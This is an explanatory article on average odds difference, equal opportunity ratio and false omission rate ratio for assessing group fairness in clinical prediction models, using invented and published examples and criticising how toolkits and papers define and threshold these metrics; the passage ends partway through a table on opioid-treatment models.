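# Average odds difference, equal opportunity ratio and false omission rate ratio in clinical prediction models

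## How a risk score becomes right and wrong calls in each patient group

Researchers use average odds difference, equal opportunity ratio and false omission rate ratio to check whether a clinical prediction model errs more often, or in a different way, for one group of patients than for another. Average odds difference averages the gaps between two groups in the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Equal opportunity ratio compares only their true positive rates. False omission rate ratio compares how often patients whom the model did not flag turn out to have the condition. Each is calculated from four counts of patients per group, and much of the difficulty in interpreting them comes from how those counts arise.

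### From probability to flag

A clinical prediction model takes information about a patient, such as age, blood pressure or a scan, and returns a probability. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that the patient has a condition now, and prognostic models estimate the chance that a given outcome will occur within a set period. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the reporting guideline for such models, lists the Gail model for breast cancer, the Framingham risk score for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for osteoporotic fractures as well-known examples. Doctors use these models to decide whether to refer a patient for further tests, start a treatment or recommend a change in lifestyle. Errors can be counted by group in the same way whether the model is a regression equation with a handful of predictors or a deep neural network, because the count needs only the model's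 output, the patient's actual outcome and the patient's group.

ADNEX, for example, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A surgeon can use this estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates ADNEX on data from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

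Someone has to choose a decision threshold to turn a probability into a yes or no. Patients at or above the threshold are flagged for some action. The usual recommendation for ADNEX is 10%. Of women whose risk is exactly 10%, one in ten has cancer, so a surgeon who chooses advanced surgery for them accepts nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. In general, a threshold *t* implies that the harm of a false alarm is *t*/(1 − *t*) times the benefit of a correct flag, which at 10% is one ninth. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced a range of reasonable thresholds for ADNEX, from 5% (up to 19 false alarms per cancer found) to 40% (up to three false alarms for every two cancers found).

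Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should rest on medical trade-offs of this kind. They reject the common practice of choosing the threshold that maximises a statistic such as the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity matter equally, which is almost never true in medicine. The threshold also affects measured fairness, because lowering it flags more patients, sick and healthy alike, and so changes every count on which the three metrics depend. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) found 63 fairness metrics in the literature and classed 33 as threshold-dependent. They object that the threshold may have no clinical rationale, which would make the resulting judgement of fairness arbitrary too.

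Deriving the trade-off from the threshold also assumes that the model's probabilities are about right. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk have the outcome. ADNEX underestimated risk in the evaluation, where malignant tumours were 23% more frequent than its probabilities implied. By contrast, the Pooled Cohort Equations, which US doctors long used to decide who should take statins, overestimate ten-year cardiovascular risk by 40% to 80%, according to *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*.

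Miscalibration becomes a fairness problem when it differs between groups. Suppose a model reports half the true risk for one group and the correct risk for another. A 10% threshold then flags patients in the first group only when their true risk reaches 20%, but flags patients in the second group at 10%. The model can still look well calibrated across all patients if an overestimate elsewhere offsets the underestimate. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also warn against reading a calibrated score as the probability for one individual, since it gives only how often the outcome occurs among everyone who received that score.

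### Four counts, four rates

Once the true outcomes are known, each patient falls into one of four categories. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour (true positives, TP) and 164 had a benign one (false positives, FP). Of the 316 women it did not flag, 296 had a benign tumour (true negatives, TN) and 20 had a malignant one (false negatives, FN). "Positive" means that the outcome or the flag is present, which in medicine is usually bad for the patient.

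Four rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | Formula | Patients in the denominator | ADNEX at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, or prevalence | (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | Everyone | 434/894 = 49% |
| True positive rate (TPR), also sensitivity or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Patients with the outcome | 414/434 = 95% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Patients without the outcome | 164/460 = 36% |
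| False omission rate (FOR) | FN / (FN + TN) | Patients without a flag | 20/316 = 6% |

TPR is the share of patients with the outcome who were flagged, and FPR is the share of patients without the outcome who were flagged. FOR is the share of unflagged patients who have the outcome. The same 20 missed cancers therefore give two different percentages. They are 4.6% of the 434 women with cancer, which is the miss rate (one minus the TPR), and 6.3% of the 316 women without a flag, which is the FOR. The two figures are close for ADNEX because about half of the women had cancer and the two denominators are similar in size. In screening, where few patients have the disease, the miss rate and the FOR can differ greatly.

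A doctor seeing an unflagged patient does not know the patient's true state, so the relevant figure for her is the FOR, or equally the negative predictive value (NPV), which is one minus the FOR. Van Calster and colleagues consider predictive values more clinically relevant than sensitivity and specificity because sensitivity is conditional on an outcome that nobody knows at the time of prediction. A patient group might instead ask a hospital what share of the group's members who had the cancer were caught by the model, which is the TPR.

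"True state" here means the state in the records, which can be a poor proxy for the patient's actual health. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a commercial model in the United States that selected patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Less money had gone to Black patients than to equally sick white patients, so at the same score Black patients were in worse health. Counting true and false positives against recorded costs would have measured how well the model identified high spending rather than serious illness. With a prognostic model, a flag may also lead to treatment that prevents the outcome, and the patient is then counted as a false positive.

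### An invented example

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 11,000 patients and wants to know whether it works as well for a minority of 1,000 as for the other 10,000. The larger group is the reference group, and the smaller is the comparison group. The hospital uses the same decision threshold for both. The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Reference group | Comparison group |
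|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the outcome | 1,000 | 200 |
| True positives (TP) | 800 | 140 |
| False negatives (FN) | 200 | 60 |
| False positives (FP) | 900 | 160 |
| True negatives (TN) | 8,100 | 640 |
| Patients with a flag (TP + FP) | 1,700 | 300 |
| Patients without a flag (FN + TN) | 8,300 | 700 |

Dividing within each column gives the rates.

| | Reference group | Comparison group |
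|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,000/10,000 = 10% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| TPR | 800/1,000 = 80% | 140/200 = 70% |
| FPR | 900/9,000 = 10% | 160/800 = 20% |
| FOR | 200/8,300 = 2.4% | 60/700 = 8.6% |

The outcome is twice as common in the comparison group as in the reference group. The model correctly flags a smaller share of the comparison group's patients who have the outcome and wrongly flags a larger share of those who do not. Roughly one in 12 unflagged patients in the comparison group has the outcome, compared with one in 42 in the reference group.

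An evaluation of all 11,000 patients together would show little of this. The pooled TPR is 940/1,200, or 78%, and the pooled FOR is 260/9,000, or 2.9%. Both are close to the reference group's figures because 10,000 of the 11,000 patients are in that group. Matos and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for good overall performance that conceals poor performance in a subgroup.

### Separation and sufficiency

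Fairness criteria fall into two families, depending on their denominator. *Y* is the outcome, *D* is the flag and *A* is the patient's group.

**Separation** requires that the flag be independent of the group among patients with the same true state (*D* ⊥ *A* | *Y*). With a yes/no flag this comes down to two equations:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = reference) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = comparison)

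P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *A* = reference) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *A* = comparison)

Equalized odds requires both equal TPRs (the upper equation) and equal FPRs (the lower equation). Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only equal TPRs. Gao and colleagues give a clinical example of each. A study of models that read chest X-rays used equal opportunity because the concern was missed disease, which delays care. A study of rapid COVID-19 screening in emergency departments used equalized odds because missed infections leave patients without adequate monitoring and false alarms lead to unnecessary tests.

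**Sufficiency** reverses the condition and requires the outcome to be independent of the group among patients with the same model output (*Y* ⊥ *A* | *D*). Flagged patients should be equally likely to have the outcome whatever their group, and the same applies to unflagged patients. This again gives two equations, one for the positive predictive value (PPV, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome) and one for the NPV. Requiring equal NPVs is the same as requiring equal FORs.

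Average odds difference and equal opportunity ratio are measures of separation, and false omission rate ratio is a measure of sufficiency. The invented model violates separation in both true positive rates and false positive rates. Its results on sufficiency are mixed because the PPVs are nearly identical, at 800/1,700 (47.1%) and 140/300 (46.7%), but the FORs are far apart. A flagged patient is about equally likely to have the outcome in either group, but an unflagged patient is much more likely to have it in the comparison group.

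As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan show, a score that is calibrated in every group satisfies sufficiency with respect to the full score. The flag may still violate sufficiency, because it combines all scores on the same side of the threshold. If most unflagged patients have a risk of 1% in one group and 8% in another, a perfectly calibrated model with a 10% threshold will still produce very different FORs.

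A third family, independence, requires equal flag rates across groups regardless of outcome. Health researchers seldom use it, according to Gao and colleagues, because many conditions are more common in some groups than in others. Multiple sclerosis, for instance, affects more women than men.

All of these criteria are forms of group fairness, which compares group averages. Suppose that of the 200 comparison patients with the outcome, 100 are over 65 and 100 are younger. The 140 true positives could include 70 older and 70 younger patients, or 45 older and 95 younger. The group's TPR is 70% either way. Individual fairness instead requires similar predictions for similar patients, but it needs a measure of similarity, which is hard to agree on. Only two of the 63 metrics that Matos and colleagues found assess individual fairness.

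### Signs and ratios

Differences are always the comparison group's rate minus the reference group's, and ratios are the comparison group's rate divided by the reference group's. In the invented example, the base rate is 20% in the comparison group and 10% in the reference group, so the difference is +10 percentage points and the ratio is 2. Equal rates give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. A ratio above 1 is good for the comparison group if the rate is the TPR, which should be high, but bad if it is the FOR, which should be low.

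AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit from IBM, follows the same convention but labels the groups "unprivileged" and "privileged". By contrast, *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to the Fairlearn toolkit, describes functions that compare flag rates by subtracting the lowest group's rate from the highest and dividing the lowest by the highest. Applied to the base rates above, these calculations would give a difference of 10 points and a ratio of 0.5, even if the two groups' rates were swapped. The results therefore show the size of a gap but not which group has the higher rate.

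AIF360's formulas treat the "favorable" label as the positive one, which suits a loan or a job offer but can mislead medical users. If an analyst enters "no disease" as the favorable label, healthy patients without a flag become the true positives. For the comparison group, the software would then report a TPR of 640/800, or 80%, instead of the clinical 70%. It would report an FOR of 160/300, or 53%, instead of the clinical 8.6%, because it would be calculating the share of flagged patients who are healthy. To get the clinical rates, the analyst has to enter the disease as the favorable label, even though it is not a favorable outcome.

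## Average odds difference

AIF360 calculates average odds difference (AOD) with this formula:

AOD = ½ × [(FPR(comparison) − FPR(reference)) + (TPR(comparison) − TPR(reference))]

Average odds difference ranges from −1 to 1, and the target is 0. Despite its name, it does not use odds in the statistical sense (a probability divided by one minus that probability).

*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced the toolkit and used average odds difference as one of four metrics to compare methods of reducing bias in models of income, credit and criminal reoffending. They interpreted 0 as equal benefit to both groups, a negative value as greater benefit to the privileged group and a positive value as greater benefit to the unprivileged group. A clinical flag, unlike a loan, is not always a benefit, since it may lead to an unnecessary operation. In medicine, a positive value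 therefore means only that the model flags the comparison group more often, averaged over patients with and without the outcome.

### The criterion behind the metric

The metric is meant to measure departures from equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* as an alternative to equal flag rates. They objected that a model can flag the same share of each group while selecting carefully in one and almost at random in the other. They also objected that if the outcome is more common in one group, even a model that makes no mistakes fails to meet the equal flag rates criterion. A perfect model always satisfies equalized odds. Equalized odds also requires accuracy to be equally high in every group, so it penalises a model that works well only for the majority.

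Hardt and colleagues plot each group as a point, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. A model satisfies equalized odds if and only if the two points coincide. In the invented example, the reference group is at (0.10, 0.80) and the comparison group is at (0.20, 0.70). The comparison group's point is lower and further to the right, so the model performs worse for that group on both rates.

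The criterion, like any measure based on it, depends only on the outcome, the flag and the group. Hardt and colleagues use two lending scenarios to show why this is a limitation. In one, the best score uses group membership directly, or a stand-in for it such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses only income, which affects repayment and happens to differ between the groups. Many people would judge these two scores differently, but the scenarios produce exactly the same joint distribution of scores, outcomes and groups, so no test that uses only those three variables can tell them apart.

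Two groups of real patients will almost never have identical true positive and false positive rates, so an evaluator needs to measure how far apart the groups' rates are. Average odds difference does this poorly because it adds the gaps in the two rates with their signs, so a positive gap can cancel a negative one.

### How the two gaps cancel

In the invented example, the FPR is 10 points higher in the comparison group and the TPR is 10 points lower:

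AOD = ½ × [(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.70 − 0.80)] = ½ × (0.10 − 0.10) = 0

The metric takes its ideal value of 0 even though the model has higher false positive and false negative rates for the comparison group. Even the largest possible differences can cancel. If a model were right about every reference patient and wrong about every comparison patient, the FPR difference would be +1, the TPR difference would be −1, and the average would again be 0.

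AIF360's documentation nevertheless states that "a value of 0 indicates equality of odds". Equal TPRs and equal FPRs do give a value of 0, but so do TPR and FPR differences that cancel out. In April 2024 a user objected on AIF360's *Issues* page that the metric "is wrongly represented as an equalized odds relaxation". The documentation still calls it a relaxed version of equality of odds. The phrase is defensible in a strict logical sense, since any model that satisfies equalized odds also has an average odds difference of 0. But equal opportunity, the relaxation that Hardt and colleagues proposed, still requires equal TPRs, whereas an average odds difference of 0 requires only that the TPR and FPR differences sum to zero.

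The same mistake appears on the Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* page, which describes 0 as perfect fairness under equalized odds, and in IBM's *Average odds difference metric*, a 2025 documentation page, which describes it as both groups having equal odds. IBM's page also introduces the metric as a difference in false positive and false negative rates, although the formulas it lists are for the false positive and true positive rates. This error matters because averaging the differences in the two error rates for the invented example would give ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, which would reveal the problem that the actual formula misses.

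### What the signed average measures

Average odds difference can be interpreted as the gap between two groups in the share of patients the model would flag if exactly half of each group had the outcome. For each group, that share is (TPR + FPR)/2. In a sample of 1,000 such patients from the reference group, the model would flag 400 of the 500 with the outcome and 50 of the 500 without it, or 45% in all. In the same size sample from the comparison group, it would flag 350 and 100, which is also 45%, so the average odds difference is zero.

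The metric therefore detects over-flagging and under-flagging. The real flag rates in the example are 17% and 30%, but the metric compares the groups as if both had a base rate of 50%, at which the model would flag them equally often. If the comparison group had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%, the model would flag 55% of that group at a 50% base rate, and the metric would be +0.10. This pattern is likely when a model gives higher scores to both the sick and the healthy patients in one group, so that more of each cross the threshold.

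What the metric cannot register is worse discrimination, meaning a weaker ability to separate patients with the outcome from patients without it. The difference in balanced accuracy picks this up. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the TPR and the true negative rate (one minus the FPR), so the difference between groups is

½ × (TPR difference − FPR difference)

The difference in balanced accuracy has the same formula as the average odds difference, except that the sign of the FPR term is reversed. In the invented example, balanced accuracy is 85% for the reference group and 75% for the comparison group, a difference of −0.10. In the over-flagging variant, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%, balanced accuracy is 85% in both groups and the difference is 0. The average odds difference misses TPR and FPR gaps that are equal in size and opposite in direction, while the difference in balanced accuracy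 misses gaps that are equal in size and in the same direction.

How much this matters depends on the kind of bias one expects. When Bellamy and colleagues tested models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, their four fairness metrics seemed to be correlated. One would expect this if a model simply favours one group, because both qualified and unqualified members of the other group then receive fewer positive predictions, which gives the two gaps the same sign. A common worry in medicine is that a model has learned from too few patients of some group and predicts less well for them. This tends to lower the TPR and raise the FPR, so the gaps have opposite signs and cancel.

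### The absolute average and the larger gap

Two other measures remove the problem by dropping the signs. The **average absolute odds difference**, which AIF360 also provides under the name "average odds error", is

½ × (|FPR difference| + |TPR difference|)

The **equalized odds difference** is the larger of |FPR difference| and |TPR difference|. It is 0 only when the two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, so a value of 0 means equalized odds.

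The table compares the measures for three versions of the comparison group. The reference group has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% throughout.

| Comparison group | Average odds difference | Difference in balanced accuracy | Average absolute odds difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 70%, FPR 20% (the invented example) | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| TPR 90%, FPR 20% (over-flagging) | +0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
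| TPR 60%, FPR 10% (missed cases only) | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The absolute average equals the size of the signed average or of the difference in balanced accuracy, whichever is larger. It can therefore detect both over-flagging and worse discrimination, but it does not show which is present or which group is worse off. When only one of the two rates differs between groups, the absolute average is half that gap, as the bottom row shows, whereas the equalized odds difference is the full gap.

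Fairlearn's developers debated these options in *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, when a contributor proposed adding an averaged metric. One maintainer noticed that AIF360's version lets the two differences "cancel out". This surprised another maintainer, since people look at the FPR and TPR separately to see what overall accuracy conceals. The second maintainer disliked even the absolute average, because a very good result on one rate can make up for a very bad one on the other, and generally advised reporting the false positive and false negative rates separately. Fairlearn now returns the larger gap by default and offers the mean of the two as an option.

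*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), a study of emergency triage and discharge decisions, uses the average absolute odds difference as its primary fairness metric. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (2025) also uses this metric. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), on medication for opioid use disorder, uses the equalized odds difference, abbreviated as EOD. Other papers use EOD for the equal opportunity difference, which is the TPR difference alone, so readers have to check the formula before comparing results.

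### Where the ±0.1 tolerance comes from

Many evaluations accept an average odds difference between −0.1 and 0.1. *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data* (Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues, 2022) applies this range to models of cardiovascular disease and of death within 30 days, citing AIF360's 2018 material. In their paper on the toolkit, Bellamy and colleagues report that user feedback on its interactive web demonstration led them to show a colour-coded range of values considered fair or biased, but they do not derive the range. It may well have begun as a display aid for people new to the subject.

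Other sources have since adopted the 0.1 limit without justifying it. KenSci's *Healthcare-specific tools for bias analysis* gives −0.1 to 0.1 as the "fair" range for differences between groups in general, and Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff* page calls the same range acceptable for this metric. Bhanot and colleagues extended the limit to the equalized odds difference by analogy. *Transferring healthcare risk prediction models between Medicaid populations* (2026) also applies 0.1 to the equalized odds difference, and *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* (2025) applies ±0.1 to the TPR difference alone.

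The same limit is much stricter for some of these metrics than for others. An equalized odds difference of at most 0.1 keeps the TPR and FPR gaps each within 10 percentage points. An average absolute odds difference of at most 0.1 allows one gap of up to 20 points if the other is zero. A signed average within ±0.1 does not usefully limit either gap, because a TPR that is 50 points lower and an FPR that is 40 points higher average to −0.05, which passes.

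A limit of 0.1 also has no fixed clinical meaning. In the invented comparison group, a 10-point drop in TPR means the model misses 20 more patients with the condition, while a 10-point rise in FPR means 80 more patients with a false alarm. Average odds difference gives the two gaps equal weight, regardless of how much harm a missed case or a false alarm does. Van Calster and colleagues' objection to the Youden index applies here too.

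### Two clinical evaluations

*Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, a 2026 audit of a neural network that detects pneumonia, shows real gaps with opposite signs. The test set contained 250 images with pneumonia and 250 without for each sex. The model found 200 of the women's pneumonia cases and 205 of the men's, and gave false alarms for 73 women and 55 men. The audit reports the gaps separately, but its counts are enough to calculate the combined measures, with women as the comparison group:

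| | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 80.0% | 82.0% | −2.0 points |
| FPR | 29.2% | 22.0% | +7.2 points |

The average odds difference is ½ × (0.072 − 0.020) = +0.026. The average absolute odds difference is 0.046, and the equalized odds difference is 0.072. Under AIF360's sign convention, +0.026 would mean that the model benefits women, although both observed error rates are higher for women. The evidence is stronger for the extra false alarms than for the extra missed cases. The 95% confidence interval for the FPR gap excludes zero, but the interval for the TPR gap includes it, so women may not really have more missed cases. The signed average is only about a third of the FPR gap.

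Rocha and Krohling (2026), in *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy*, report average odds difference for models that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. They tested three types of classifier on three image collections, with and without methods for reducing bias, and averaged the results over repeated runs. On the collection from the Hospital Italiano de Buenos Aires, which contains 1,163 lesions, a decision tree without bias reduction had an average odds difference of 0.097. It would therefore pass the ±0.1 test, even though its TPR gap between men and women was 0.186. If the published values keep their signs, the FPR gap was under one percentage point, so the average was about half the TPR gap.

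A nearest-neighbour classifier on the same images had a TPR gap of 0.133 and an average odds difference of 0.059. The TPR and FPR gaps must have partly cancelled, because two gaps in the same direction would average at least half of 0.133, or about 0.066. The size of the FPR gap is unclear. Rocha and Krohling define the metric with signs, but every value in their tables is positive, so the tables may report only absolute values. If the signs were kept, the FPR gap was about 1.5 points in the opposite direction from the TPR gap. If they were dropped, it could instead have been about 25 points in that direction.

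The average odds difference can also reveal a disparity that the TPR gap alone would miss. On PAD-UFES-20, a collection of photographs taken with mobile devices, the nearest-neighbour classifier had a TPR gap of only 0.041 between patients with lighter and darker skin, but an average odds difference of 0.214. The FPR gap must therefore have been at least 0.39, whether or not the two gaps had the same sign.

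Cancellation also affected the ranking of the bias reduction methods. In the comparison of men and women on PAD-UFES-20, a neural network with corrections before, during and after training had the lowest average odds difference, 0.014. The same network with only the correction after training had a higher average odds difference, 0.027, but a smaller TPR gap, 0.026 compared with 0.040. Half of 0.040 is 0.020, so the best-ranked method could only average 0.014 if, in at least some runs, an FPR gap in the opposite direction offset part of its TPR gap.

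## Equal opportunity ratio

Equal opportunity ratio uses only one of the two rates that average odds difference combines, so gaps in the two rates cannot cancel:

Equal opportunity ratio = TPR(comparison) / TPR(reference)

The target equal opportunity ratio is 1, which means that patients with the outcome are equally likely to be flagged in both groups. In the invented example, the ratio is 0.70/0.80 = 0.875, so a patient with the outcome is 12.5% less likely to be flagged in the comparison group than in the reference group. The average odds difference for the same data is 0.

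Equal opportunity is a popular criterion. For *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) looked for recent studies in any field that measured the fairness of a machine learning model. Of the 21 they found, 11 used equal opportunity, 10 used equal flag rates, eight used equalized odds and one used average odds. Barr and colleagues write equal opportunity as a ratio of TPRs, though other researchers report the difference.

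### Why only patients with the outcome count

Hardt and colleagues thought of the positive outcome, such as repaying a loan, as the "advantaged" one. Under equal opportunity, people who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan whatever their group, but nothing is required for people who would default. Equal opportunity usually reduces accuracy less than equalized odds does.

In medicine the outcome is rarely an advantage, but the argument still works if a flag leads to help that patients with the outcome need. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026) chose equal opportunity in *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure* because a patient whom the model misses may wait longer for monitoring, follow-up care or social support. The argument is weaker when a false alarm can lead to serious harm, such as advanced surgery for a woman with a benign ovarian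 tumour.

### Several groups, and a shared abbreviation

With more than two groups, some researchers divide the smallest TPR by the largest. If the invented hospital had a third group with a TPR of 60%, the ratio would be 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Like Fairlearn's lowest-over-highest ratios, it doesn't show which group has the lowest rate, and it leaves out every group between the extremes. It also tends to fall below 1 by chance alone when groups are small.

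*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* uses the smallest-over-largest version and abbreviates it to EOR. EOR can also stand for the equalized odds ratio, which also accounts for false positives. Fairlearn calculates the equalized odds ratio as the smaller of the TPR ratio and the FPR ratio, each calculated as the lowest rate divided by the highest. For the two groups in the invented example, these are 0.875 and 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, so the equalized odds ratio is 0.5. The same model could therefore have a reported EOR of 0.875 or 0.5. Barr and colleagues define equalized odds as two ratios, one of false positive rates and one of false negative rates. With the comparison group's rates in the numerator, these would be 2 and 1.5 in the example.

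### The ratio of missed-case rates

The 1.5 in that pair is the ratio of missed-case rates. The invented model misses 30% of comparison patients with the outcome and 20% of reference patients with it, and 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. So a comparison patient with the outcome is 12.5% less likely to be found and 50% more likely to be missed. Both statements are correct and come from the same four counts, but the second sounds much worse.

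How far the two ratios diverge depends on the model's overall sensitivity:

| Reference TPR | Comparison TPR | Difference | Equal opportunity ratio | Ratio of missed-case rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96% | −2 points | 0.98 | 4/2 = 2 |
| 80% | 70% | −10 points | 0.875 | 30/20 = 1.5 |
| 2% | 1% | −1 point | 0.5 | 99/98 = 1.01 |

The top row is typical of a test meant to rule out a dangerous disease. Out of every 1,000 patients with the disease in each group, the model misses 20 in the reference group and 40 in the comparison group. The comparison group's miss rate is twice as high, but the equal opportunity ratio is still close to 1.

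In the bottom row, the ratio of missed-case rates hardly changes. *Adaptation of a fair individualized polysocial risk score for hospitalization risk prediction* (Gou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. The researchers predicted hospital admission within a year for 17,857 adults in primary care from their age, sex, ethnicity and social circumstances. Only 4.2% of the patients were admitted. When the researchers trained their model without rebalancing the data, its missed-case ratios by age, sex and ethnicity were between 0.991 and 1.004. They took this as a sign that moderate predictive performance and equity can go together. But the ratios were close to 1 because the model missed about 99% or more of the admitted patients in every group.

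Training on a sample with fewer non-admitted patients produced a model that missed 48% of admitted patients under 65 and 23% of older ones, a ratio of 2.08. By this ratio the model is far less fair, but it found many more admitted patients in both age groups than the "fair" version, which missed more than 99% of each group. It presumably also raised many more false alarms, which neither ratio measures.

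### Differences and ratios

Many researchers seem to choose by habit whether to compare rates by subtracting or by dividing. In *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) asked five teams who had trained models with one of the two methods why they had chosen it. All five had used differences because earlier papers did.

The two are closely related. Define the ratio gap as 1 minus the smaller rate divided by the larger. Then

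ratio gap = 1 − smaller/larger = (larger − smaller)/larger = difference/larger rate

For the TPRs in the invented example, the ratio gap is 0.10/0.80 = 0.125, which is 1 − 0.875. Since no rate exceeds 1, the ratio gap is never smaller than the difference. A limit of 0.2 on the ratio gap therefore keeps the difference within 0.2, but a limit of 0.2 on the difference can still allow a larger ratio gap. For example, false positive rates of 1% and 2% differ by only one percentage point, but the ratio gap is 0.5, and people in one group are twice as likely to get a false alarm.

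Yeh, Metevier and colleagues also drew 1.5 million logistic regression models at random and applied them to data on criminal reoffending and political lies. When they withheld race or party from the models, the differences in false positive and false negative rates fell within a much smaller range, while the ratio gaps still ran from 0 to 1. A model may therefore meet a limit on the difference even if nobody has made it fair. They recommend ratios unless there is a reason to prefer differences for the application, and they advise researchers who use differences to report both.

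For a highly sensitive test, this advice works only if the ratio compares missed-case rates rather than TPRs. With TPRs of 98% and 96%, the TPR ratio gap is 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204, almost the same as the difference, because dividing by a number close to 1 changes little. The corresponding missed-case rates of 2% and 4% give a ratio gap of 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. If both TPRs are at least 90%, a two-point difference always gives a TPR ratio gap between 0.020 and 0.022, while the missed-case ratio gap ranges from 0.2 (rates of 8% and 10%) to 1 (rates of 0% and 2%).

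Yeh, Metevier and colleagues measure equal opportunity by the false negative rate, so their argument for ratios supports using the ratio of false negative rates. It gives little support to the equal opportunity ratio as usually defined, which is the ratio of true positive rates (TPRs). For a sensitive test, replacing the TPR difference with the TPR ratio has almost no benefit.

The difference is still worth keeping because the ratio doesn't show how many more patients are missed. A rise in the missed-case rate from 2% to 4% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% both give a ratio of 2, but the first means 20 more missed patients per 1,000 cases and the second means one more.

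### The four-fifths rule

Many evaluations accept a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. The lower limit comes from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, whose guidelines treat a hiring rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The upper limit is 1/0.80, so that swapping the two groups does not change whether the ratio is accepted.

The rule originally compared the shares of applicants who were hired. The nearest equivalent for a clinical model is the flag rate, the share of all patients flagged, whether or not they have the outcome. Hardt and colleagues describe an early translation of the rule into machine learning that compared flag rates. Applying the rule to TPRs changes the quantity being compared as well as the field.

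Disparate impact is the US legal doctrine on neutral policies that hurt one group more than another, and the four-fifths rule is only one part of it. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue that AI researchers took the rule out of its legal context, treated it as the whole doctrine and built it into popular software toolkits. They call this "epistemic trespassing" and argue that the resulting metric carries moral implications and risks of harm that the original rule did not. In law, a ratio below four-fifths does not settle a discrimination case, because the employer can still defend the hiring practice as necessary for the job. Gou and colleagues, by contrast, interpret any ratio outside 0.8 to 1.25 as a fairness violation.

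There is no medical reason for the 20% figure either. If a test finds 98% of cases in the reference group, the rule allows a TPR as low as 78.4% in the comparison group. The test would then miss 21.6% of that group's cases, nearly 11 times the reference group's rate of 2%. The same rule applied to missed-case rates would require a TPR of at least 97.5%. The invented model passes on its TPR ratio of 0.875 but fails on its missed-case ratio of 1.5. When the comparison group has the lower TPR, the missed-case version is stricter than the TPR version if the reference TPR is above about 56%, and less strict below it.

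Yeh, Lee and colleagues applied the range to missed-case rates in their heart failure study. They used the records of 6,207 patients at University of Florida Health to predict readmission for heart failure or death within six months of a hospital stay. They built separate models for heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, in which the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat, and heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, in which it pumps out less.

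| Form of heart failure | Groups compared | Missed-case ratio | After bias reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved ejection fraction | Black / white | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Reduced ejection fraction | Hispanic / white | 1.22 | 0.99 |

The model for preserved ejection fraction missed a smaller proportion of Black patients than of white patients, and the model for reduced ejection fraction missed a larger proportion of Hispanic patients. The paper describes both results as a bias "toward" the minority group, although only the first favours that group. It also states that the ratios fall within 0.80 to 1.25, but the first is 0.7834 before rounding. That ratio comes from a test set of only about 280 patients, so chance may have affected it considerably.

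Converting a missed-case ratio into an equal opportunity ratio requires the underlying rates. If the model missed 10% of white patients with the outcome, a missed-case ratio of 1.22 would mean an equal opportunity ratio of 0.98. If it missed 50%, the equal opportunity ratio would be 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule even though the missed-case ratio passes.

### False alarms

The equal opportunity ratio is calculated only from patients who have the outcome, so a model that flags every patient has a TPR of 100% in every group and a perfect ratio. The opioid-treatment study shows how much the ratio can leave out about patients without the outcome.

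*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* covers 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment with medication for opioid use disorder in the United States between 2015 and 2019. The researchers trained four types of model on information recorded at admission to predict whether a patient would drop out early and whether a patient would stay for more than 180 days. None of the models predicted either outcome well. The table gives the ratio of the smallest TPR to the largest, as a range across the four types of model.

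| Groups compared | Early dropout | Staying beyond 180 days |
|---|---|---|
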